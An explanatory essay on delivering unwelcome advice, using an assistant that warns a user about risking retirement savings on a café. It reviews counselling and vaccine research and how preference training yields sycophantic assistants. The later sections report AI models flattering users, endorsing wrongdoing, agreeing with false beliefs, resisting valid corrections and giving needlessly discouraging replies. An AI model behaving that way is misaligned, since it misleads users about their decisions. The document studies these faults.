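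People who received criticism from AI systems sometimes took it personally. Novice counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) got AI feedback on most of their replies to simulated clients, and some found it overwhelming. One said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), one academic reviewer complained that the AI was "like a critic" that found fault with a finished draft. Others ignored feedback they thought was generic. These interviews show that AI criticism can hurt, but they don't show whether criticism from a human would have hurt more.

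In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers received feedback from a language model, an expert or a fellow student, and had to guess its source. Their positive and negative emotions did not differ significantly by source, but they tended to feel better when the feedback was better. They accepted the model's feedback more readily when they mistook it for a person's. This could mean that the AI label puts people off, or that trainees who liked the feedback assumed a human had written it.

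Privacy may help with one part of the threat. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) tested a robot tutor that adapted how it delivered criticism when a bystander was present. Evidence that this reduced embarrassment was inconclusive, and some learners felt awkward simply because another person was there. A private chat removes the onlooker but not the judgement, and some learners called the robot's feedback rude or impolite even when it had adapted to the audience.

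An assistant also lacks the relationship that can make criticism easier to bear. *Who do we follow online?* describes a theory that people may trust a friend's or parent's advice as caring even without expertise, and may resist it less than a doctor's because it seems less manipulative. In *Tailored to you*, repeated conversations affected people's closeness to an AI more than personalisation did. But a sister who criticises the café plan risks an argument, so the user can infer that she cares. An assistant takes no such risk, so the same criticism from it is weaker evidence of concern.

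An AI assistant has one advantage over the people around the user, who may have a stake in the decision. The friend wants the money for the café, and a sister might be thinking of her inheritance. The assistant gains nothing from either choice, provided that neither its developer nor the business deploying it has a product to sell the user instead.

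## Permission, timing and the cases where plain speech works better

The café user asked the assistant to polish a plan, so a warning about the money is advice they didn't ask for. How they receive it depends partly on what comes before it. In some studies, people responded best when the adviser listened and asked questions first, and in others when the adviser simply announced what should happen next.

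### What comes before the advice

Users can invite advice more or less clearly. They might write "Is this wise?", "I'm a little nervous about the amount", "I've decided to invest", or only "Please polish this." *When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) cites a 2000 study by Goldsmith, which found that where advice comes in a conversation affects how far people see it as solicited and how much it threatens their face.

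Feng recommends that advisers offer emotional support, then ask about the problem, and only then give advice. The support should ease the person's distress. The questions help the adviser find out whether advice is needed and avoid recommending something the person has already tried. Answering them also lets the person show that they understand their own situation.

To test this order, Feng had 572 American and 540 Chinese students imagine that they had failed an exam or were underpaid in a part-time job. Each read a conversation with a friend who gave good advice. Feng randomly varied whether the friend also offered support or analysed the problem, and whether this came before or after the advice. Students rated the advice and their intention to follow it on a scale of 1 to 7.

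| | Rated quality | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the advice | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Support after the advice | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No support | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Analysis before the advice | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Analysis after the advice | 5.15 | 4.96 |
| No analysis | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Each step raised intention to act by about half a point when it came before the advice, and by much less when it came after. Students' intention to act was also stronger when support came before analysis (6.11) than after it (5.64).

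The full sequence, however, scored highest only on intention to act. Its average quality score was 5.68, compared with about 6.1 for advice with only one of the two steps before it. The second figure is an estimate from the averages in the table and assumes the groups were about the same size.

In both scenarios the student had said they didn't know what to do, which invited advice. Feng expects support and questions to help more when nobody has asked for advice, but the experiment did not test that.

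An adviser can also ask permission. The two experiments in *Advise with Permission?* (2017) compared advice that people had agreed to hear, advice that the adviser volunteered, and advice given after the person had declined it. Advice given after a refusal scored lowest on rated quality and on intention to act. In the first experiment, asking permission led to a stronger intention to act than volunteering advice did only when the task was highly personal. Permission had a clearer advantage in the second experiment, which did not use students.

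These results suggest that the assistant should ask permission to give advice only when it could honestly leave that advice out. If it asks "Would you like my opinion of the plan?" and the user says no, it must either override the refusal or stay silent about a danger to the user's savings.

### Asking, informing and asking again

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that the psychologist William Miller first described in 1983, for people with drinking problems. Miller and Rose explain in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that it treats these people as ambivalent, with reasons both to change and to carry on. If the counsellor argues for change, the client tends to argue against it, so the counsellor tries to get the client to voice the arguments for change.

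Counsellors who use the method often give information by asking, informing and asking again. With the café user, this might go as follows:

1. **Ask** what the person already knows or thinks: "What would you live on if the café closed?"
2. **Inform** them, plainly and briefly: "On these figures, you would lose most of your retirement savings."
3. **Ask again** what they make of it: "How does that fit with the retirement you want?"

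The second step can be completely direct about the danger. But an adviser who stops after these three steps has not recommended anything, and a hopeful user may not work out a recommendation alone. The method allows the adviser to add one. Miller and Rose list explicit advice, along with empathy and a choice of options, among six features often present in effective brief treatments for drinking.

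### What the drinking trial randomised

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared this approach with confrontation. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a waiting list or to a two-session check-up in either a confrontational or a client-centred style. Counsellors using the confrontational style tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any resistance, while those using the client-centred style listened and drew out the clients' own concerns. According to Miller and Rose, the same counsellors delivered both styles, so differences between counsellors cannot explain the results.

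| Finding | Does it rest on random assignment? |
|---|---|
| Clients resisted about twice as much under the confrontational style | Yes |
| Drinking did not differ significantly between the two styles | Yes |
| Clients who had the check-up at once drank less than those who waited | Yes |
| Clients who resisted more drank more later | No |
| The more the counsellor confronted, the more the client drank a year later (correlation 0.65) | No |

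The correlation of 0.65, though striking, does not show that confrontation made people drink more. Counsellors may have confronted the clients who most firmly denied having a problem, and those clients might have drunk more anyway. The randomised comparison found no difference in drinking, but with about 14 people per group it could easily have missed one. The trial shows that arguing with people makes them argue back, which fits the research on reactance, but not that this changes what they do.

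Clients counseled in either style received feedback on their own drinking, much of it presumably unwelcome. The trial tested ways of discussing bad news but did not test whether to give it. The word "confrontation" is ambiguous. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) reports a definition of it as direct, reality-oriented feedback, but also describes a history of much harsher methods.

Later evidence on motivational interviewing is mixed. Miller and Rose count more than 200 trials, many of them positive, but some found no benefit for smoking, drug use or eating disorders. In some multi-clinic trials, it worked at some clinics but not at others. A directive approach can succeed with people who have already sought help. *Facilitating involvement in Alcoholics Anonymous during out-patient treatment* describes a trial that randomly assigned 169 patients to a directive approach to joining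 Alcoholics Anonymous, a motivational approach, or the usual treatment. Patients in the directive group reported attending more meetings and taking a more active part.

### Doctors who announce a vaccine

The strongest evidence for plain speech comes from vaccination. Opel, Heritage and Taylor (2013) filmed 111 check-ups of young children for *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*. About three-quarters of the clinicians who raised vaccines did so with an announcement, such as "Well, we have to do some shots." The others left the matter more open, for example by asking "What do you want to do about shots?" Parents resisted after 83% of the open beginnings and 26% of the announcements.

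The clinicians chose how to begin, and they used open beginnings more often with parents who had doubts about vaccines (41%, against 11% with other parents). Among the doubtful parents alone, open beginnings still met more resistance than other beginnings (89%, against 30%), but the adjusted estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.2 to 253.5. The researchers' categories may also have exaggerated the gap. They counted a parent's question as resistance, and an open beginning invites questions. They also counted "You're still declining shots?" as an open beginning, although a clinician would say that only to a parent who had refused before.

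*The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance* (Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues, 2015) analysed the same visits and found that, after an open beginning, parents were much less likely to have accepted every vaccine by the end but much more likely to rate the visit highly. In the weight-loss study, satisfaction hardly varied while attendance differed greatly. Here, a clinic that chose its approach by parents' ratings would have picked the one associated with fewer vaccinations.

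*Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 30 clinics to an hour's training in announcements, an hour's training in open conversations, or no training. The HPV vaccine prevents infections that can cause cancer, and American guidelines recommend it at age 11 or 12. Over six months, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started the vaccine rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained ones (confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7). Conversation training made no detectable difference.

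Clinicians who learned to use announcements also learned to listen. Malo, Hall and colleagues (2018) explain in *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* that both groups learned the same way to handle a worried parent: find out the main concern, acknowledge it without judgement, express commitment to the child's health, and explain the science. The training differed only in how the clinician began. Clinicians also found announcements easier to use and said they saved time, so part of the benefit may have come from busy clinicians continuing to use the method.

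Neither kind of training affected 13- to 17-year-olds, and *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* rates the certainty of the result as very low. Conversation can also work, since *Communicating effectively with patients about vaccination* reports that training in motivational interviewing improved HPV vaccination too.

*Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (Opel, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with reluctant parents, who most resemble the café user. The researchers trained clinicians to begin with an announcement and switch to motivational interviewing if parents resisted. The trial covered 24 clinics and 937 children whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines. By 19 months, 22.2% of children in the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18.2% in the other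 clinics, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained clinics also did no better on the main measure, the share of days on which a child was behind schedule. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but the researchers suggest that earlier successes may have come from parents who had no objection to begin with.

An announcement also goes further than plain speech because it presumes consent. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* describes the objection that this nudges parents without their knowledge, and could reduce trust and encourage mere acquiescence. The equivalent for the café would be to return the plan with the investment already cut to £10,000.

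### The misjudged costs of honesty

Advisers may hold back because they expect honesty to go badly. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen tested that expectation in *You can handle the truth* (2018). They randomly assigned people to be honest, to be kind, or to pay attention to how they communicated, or to imagine doing so. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine worked, the honest group had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In other experiments, people answered difficult personal questions honestly or gave negative feedback to someone close to them. People underestimated how pleasant honesty would be and how close it would bring them to others, according to UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*.

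These experiments measured how honest conversations felt, not whether anybody took advice. The conversations between close partners also drew on goodwill that a new user and an assistant don't have. Honesty can still do needless harm, and Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, give the example of telling someone that their cooking is bad. They associate the benefits of honest feedback especially with delivery that helps the recipient be receptive. The café warning is easier to justify than criticism of someone's cooking, because the user can still act on it to protect their savings.

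People also underestimate how much others want criticism. In a pilot study for *Just letting you know* (2022), only 2.6% of people told a survey administrator about the food or lipstick on the administrator's face. Nicole Abi-Esber, Jennifer Abel, Juliana Schroeder and Francesca Gino then ran five experiments with 1,984 people and found that those who could give feedback underestimated how much the other person wanted it. The gap was about half a standard deviation across ten everyday situations (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2020), and it grew as the situation became more consequential (*Give More Feedback*, Behavioral Scientist).

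The user's silence about the risk is therefore weak evidence that they don't want to hear about it. But people who want feedback in general may not welcome the news that a cherished plan is unsound. Someone told about a stain on their shirt can change the shirt without giving up a plan. PsyPost's *Psychologists conducted several experiments on giving and receiving feedback* does report one result about performance: speakers who received more feedback on a practice speech tended to improve more in the final one. This is a correlation, and partners may have said more to speakers who were keen to improve.

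### High standards and assurance

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), David Yeager and colleagues measured whether students acted on criticism. Teachers wrote critical comments on essays by 44 American seventh-grade students, who could then choose whether to revise their work. The researchers randomly attached one of two notes to each essay. One said the teacher had high expectations and knew the student could meet them. The other said only that the comments were meant as feedback. Among Black students, 71% revised their essays after the first note and 17% after the second. Among white students, the figures were 87% and 62%.

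Each percentage is based on only about 11 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers think the note worked because it addressed students' worry that criticism might reflect a teacher's prejudice or low opinion of them. The note left the criticism unchanged and gave the teacher's reason for offering it.

A comparable sentence for the café user would be "I'm holding this plan to a high standard because it involves your retirement, and I think you can find a way to back your friend that meets that standard." The assurance has to be true for this user, and it may be less believable from an assistant than from a teacher. The students were also improving an essay they still wanted to hand in, whereas the user would have to give up much of the plan.

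### When plain speech is likely to work

The HPV trial and the drinking trial differ in almost every respect, so we can't attribute the results to any single difference. The table lists the differences that most plausibly explain them, with the café for comparison.

| | HPV vaccine at 11 or 12 | Problem drinking | The café plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An injection that the clinic can give that day | Choices that recur for months | One transfer of money |
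| Recipient | Usually has no firm objection | Often wants both to change and to carry on | Wants to go ahead |
| Evidence | Clear, with an official recommendation | Clear about the harm, less so about what will help this person | Clear about the possible loss, uncertain about the café's prospects |
| Who has to act | Mostly the clinic | The drinker | The user, who must also tell a friend |

A brief, plain recommendation suits a one-off action because the person needs to agree only once. By contrast, a drinker who gives in to a counsellor on Tuesday still has to refuse a drink on Friday, when the counsellor is absent and the drinker has only their own reasons to rely on. The café investment is a single decision, which favours plain advice, but the user could agree with the assistant and change their mind an hour later when the friend calls.

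The recipient's position probably matters more. An announcement can move someone who has no strong view, and questions may help someone who is torn. Neither has worked well with people who have firmly decided against the advice, as the 2025 vaccine trial suggests. The café user seems settled, but they may have doubts they left out of a document written to sound confident, and an assistant can find out only by asking.

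When the evidence is clear, an assistant is justified in stating it plainly, whether or not the user is persuaded. With a user's plan for a café, for example, the assistant can work out the possible loss from the plan, so asking "What do you think?" about it would suggest a doubt that doesn't exist. It is better to ask about the café's chances of success, since the user may know more about them than the assistant does.

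### A warning for someone who asked for polishing

The assistant could state the main danger without asking permission, then ask about what it doesn't know:

"I can see how much you want to help your friend, and I've edited the plan below. You didn't ask about this, but I think the plan is unsound unless you have other money to retire on, because you would lose most of your savings if the café failed. I recommend putting in only what you can afford to lose. What would you live on without this money?"

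The assistant begins with support, as Feng's sequence recommends, but gives its advice without first asking about the pension. A friend could ask first in a spoken conversation, but a user who came for editing might ignore the question, copy the polished text and leave. The assistant therefore puts the warning before the edited plan, and adds "unless you have other money to retire on" so that it can give its judgement at once without pretending to know the answer.

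The assistant has also done the editing the user asked for, so they don't have to accept the advice to get it. It can ask permission before helping further, such as "Would you like me to work out a safer amount?" If the user declines, they miss the calculation but still have the warning.

If the user replies "I know, but I've decided", the assistant has some reason to try once more. In the 2013 vaccine study, clinicians repeated their recommendation to 19 parents who had resisted, and nine then accepted it. Among parents who had doubts about vaccines from the start, though, only three of 11 did. On its second attempt, the assistant might do better to ask what the user would do if the café closed in its first year, so that they can find their own reasons for caution. If they still want to go ahead, the assistant can help word the plan, as long as it does not understate the risk. It need not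 repeat the whole warning with every later draft, but it should raise the risk again if the sum grows or the user offers to guarantee the café's debts.

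## How training on user ratings weakens unwelcome advice

People who rate an AI assistant's answers for preference training usually do so right after reading them. The café user would rate the warning years before anyone could know whether it had protected their retirement. If users give low ratings to answers that disappoint them, training can make an assistant less likely to warn the next user.

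### From two answers to a trained assistant

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer questions. With requests like the café user's, it might go as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request. Answer A edits the plan and praises it, while answer B edits the plan and warns about the savings.
2. A person picks the answer they prefer.
3. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score.
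4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If 60% of people choose the praise, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4. The scores don't record why people chose, so a rater who thought the warning was wrong lowers its score as much as one who found it deflating.

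The trained assistant may favour praise far more than the raters did. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the original model. Suppose raters preferred praise to unwelcome advice 60% of the time, and the original model gave each equally often. In the idealised mathematics, a penalty weight of 1 would produce praise 60% of the time, matching the raters. A weight of 0.1 would raise the raters' 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, giving about 58 to 1, or praise 98% of the time.

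In practice, training combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written framework, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal helps determine how the assistant behaves.

### Why ratings can favour the politer answer

MacGeorge's study of friends provides numbers for a worked example comparing two ways to improve the same café warning. One makes it more polite, and the other improves its content.

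| Improvement of one standard deviation | Gain in rated quality | Gain in intention to act |
|---|---|---|
| More polite, same content | 0.71 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Better content, equally polite | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.75 |

If one standard deviation of rated quality equals one point of reward, the politer answer leads by 0.60 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 65% of raters will choose it. If raters instead chose the answer they were more likely to follow, the one with better content would lead by 0.88 points and be chosen 71% of the time.

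This example illustrates the pressure that ratings create, but it is not an estimate for AI. The coefficients come from students who judged advice from friends, much of it welcome, and did not compare two answers side by side. Polite advice also usually had good content, so raters would seldom have to choose between the two.

Both of these answers still contain the warning. The user is worse off if people mark an answer down because it contains one.

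### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or was thinking of doing.

| Material | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by AI models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 everyday requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
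| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No comparison | 47% |

In the researchers' main result, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% is apparently a gap in percentage points, since The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate on everyday requests.

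The percentages count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For everyday requests, the median model's 87% is based on 885 such answers. The human figure is 0% because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned. Even so, a model that shared the community's standards would have endorsed few of the people who wrote them. One had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

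According to The Decoder, the rate on the Reddit posts was 18% for Gemini and 79% for Qwen, a Chinese open model, so a high rate is not inevitable in an assistant.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales of 1 to 7, when the adviser took their side.

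| Effect of an adviser who agreed | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, labelled AI or human (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

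Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after agreement. Participants also trusted the agreeable adviser more, rating its competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher.

The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. People who heard the unwelcome verdict were more willing to apologise than those who heard agreement, and they rated the advice lower.

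The loss of 0.46 points in the live chat is modest, but preference training can magnify it. Users may also be unable to correct the problem by rating flattery lower, because many participants didn't recognise flattery. They often described the agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Whether a reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This suggests that an assistant can criticise someone kindly without weakening the criticism, at least in a short reply about an imagined quarrel.

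### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Three days later, the company began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a fuller account, it described adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

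The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

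This episode is the closest thing to a real-world demonstration of the problem, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a simple way that users' disappointment can lead developers to make an assistant less honest.

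### Ratings before and after regret

People may approve of an answer at first and change their minds after acting on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this in conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to Claude, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analysed.

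In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the AI's words or adopted its moral judgement, often with regret. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

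Conversations in which users came to believe something false still received above-average ratings, presumably because those users saw no reason to complain. Waiting for users to regret bad advice would therefore catch only some of it.

Users do not always object to forceful language. In some of the conversations, the assistant called a partner "toxic" and told the user "you must leave". These users had asked for a verdict and seemed to accept it. The same words might provoke reactance in someone who wanted to stay, but a developer has no reason to remove such commands if the ratings come from people who welcome them.

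This evidence is limited because only some users give ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. So this reward model did not show the tendency found in the raw ratings, but it did little to counteract it.

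### When onlookers do the rating

Ratings do not always favour gentle advice. On Reddit's relationship advice forum, readers often vote harsh replies to the top. One man wrote that he resented having to pay most of the cost of buying a house and wondered whether to leave his girlfriend. The top reply called him selfish and told him to break up because she deserved someone better. A language model given the same post thanked him for sharing his feelings.

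Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared advice from four inexpensive models with the top human replies to 11,565 posts. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as the human advisers did but were much less likely to recommend leaving. The table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how far the wording favoured leaving over staying.

| Posts | Top human reply | AI models |
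|---|---|---|
| All posts | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 891 posts that all four models classed as harmful situations | 0.64 | 0.39 on average |
| 153 posts where at least 70% of human replies favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.57 |

The middle row suggests that the models held back even though they had noticed the harm. They named the problem and then recommended an open conversation or counselling, so their advice lost directness more than honesty. They could also write more plainly than they did by default. When van Nuenen asked them to answer as a forum member would, the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%.

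Van Nuenen stresses that the forum is not a standard of good advice. Its voters reward certainty, agree most about situations that fit a familiar story, such as a controlling partner, and hear only one side. Some posters may have been hoping for permission to leave and so welcomed the blunt advice. Preference training is one possible reason for the models' caution, but the study could not separate it from other causes, such as the mix of text the models had learned from.

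The comparison suggests that it matters who rates the advice. Reddit voters are mostly onlookers who lose nothing when a stranger hears that he is selfish. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the raters were the people being criticised, or imagined that they were. A panel of strangers might likewise prefer an assistant that warns the café user, while the user might give it a thumbs-down. No experiment has asked both kinds of rater to judge the same advice, so this is only a plausible explanation.

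### Training for warmth

Developers also train assistants to sound warm, which can affect accuracy even without user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote answers from real AI conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten answers, then tested how the models answered factual and medical questions and whether they would promote conspiracy theories.

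On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. For example, when a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat, a warm model sympathised and agreed.

Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, with direct, concise and unemotional answers. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models', so the training process itself was probably not the cause. The warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth, though.

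Ibrahim and colleagues reported in the 2025 preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not change how people responded to a verdict, but they had fixed the verdict in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models decide what to say, and warmth training changed the content, possibly because human writing often combines kindness with avoiding contradiction, and a model that learns to be kind may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Ordinary tests can miss the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge.

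These questions had known answers, unlike requests for advice about savings. But the café user gives the assistant similar cues, including affection for a friend, hope, and a mistaken belief that the plan is safe.

### How recent models score

Assistants have become less sycophantic by their developers' own measures. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for advice about their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

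Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). The assistant is more likely to give way if the café user answers a first warning by saying that the friend is an excellent cook and the location is perfect than if the user accepts it in silence. However, people may also push back more in conversations that were already difficult.

Anthropic used these patterns to write practice conversations about relationships. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. Like preference training, this method compares pairs of answers, but it uses a written standard instead of the user's approval.

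Anthropic tested the next models by having them continue from the opening of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic cannot say how much of this came from the new training, because it also changed other things between the two models. The grader was also a Claude model and may share some of the faults it was meant to detect.

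These rates are not directly comparable to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found. The Reddit posts in that study all came from people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. But many people who ask Claude for guidance have a good plan, and agreeing with them is not sycophantic.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, also released in 2026, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. But it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, the company's name for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase.

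## How training for directness can backfire

Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that an assistant that flatters people less can become too discouraging. A developer who wanted plainer warnings might reward an assistant for directness. Raters can recognise a plain style in seconds but need much longer to check whether the judgement is right, so the training may reward style alone. The table shows five ways this could go wrong for the café user.

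| Failure | What the café user might read | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bluntness passes for honesty | "I'll be brutally honest. Your introduction is dull." | Apparently no direct test, and only hints from human advice |
| Criticism where none is due | "This is reckless," about a plan that risks only £500 | Direct, but mostly about stubbornness |
| False certainty | "This café will fail." | Mainly from human advice |
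| Commands in place of reasons | "Don't invest." | Direct evidence that commands persuade less, but none that this training produces them |
| The user leaves | Nothing, because they now ask a more agreeable assistant | Direct on what users prefer, weak on whether they leave |

### Bluntness that passes for honesty

The blunt reply in the first row criticises the introduction but never mentions the savings. A hurried rater might still mark it as the more honest of two replies, and an assistant trained on such ratings could learn to write "frankly" without learning to find the real problem.

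OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) includes an example of this style. A user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, and the older GPT-5.2 Instant ended its answer with a section headed "The Brutally Honest Question". The question was whether the user really couldn't find love or was surrounded by people who weren't made for the kind of love they wanted, and the second option is a compliment. OpenAI published the reply to illustrate a different fault, and a single example doesn't show how common the pattern is or what caused it.

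A measured tone is not a reliable sign of honesty either. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The AI replied in academic language that his actions seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Onlookers may reward bluntness. Reddit voters push harsh replies to the top, although they may simply agree with the verdicts. Users seem less likely to reward it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline version no special instructions. When users repeatedly pressed wrong answers on the model in an automated test, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the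 time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. The instructions changed its tone and its disagreement together, so people may have disliked either or both. Either way, developers who rewarded this version would be going against their users' ratings.

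### Assistants that stop listening

The clearest evidence of overcorrection comes from assistants that resist users who are right. Suppose the café user answers the warning with "I have a generous pension that covers all my costs." A good adviser would reconsider, but an assistant trained never to give way might repeat the warning.

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. A simulated user then offered the correct answer and added "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of resisting the user accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

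Other studies have found the same trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes changing an answer under pressure alone from changing it in response to evidence. Methods that reduced the first often reduced the second too, even when the researchers tried to improve both. The two behaviours appear to depend on overlapping parts of the model, though the overlap varied between models and tasks. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), sycophancy and willingness to update had a correlation of 0.90 across open-weight models (those anyone can download) and the methods applied to them. A lower sycophancy score may therefore mean only that a model has become less likely to change its answers for any reason.

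The trade-off can be avoided. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. When the models were told to consider how they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. In the café example, the assistant would consider what it would say if the user had written "I'm worried that this plan is reckless."

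These experiments mostly used questions with right answers, and rejecting a correction is different from finding fault with sound work. There is less evidence of undue criticism. It includes Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's admission that users had found GPT-5.2 Instant "preachy" on sensitive topics. Neither company has shown that training for directness was the cause.

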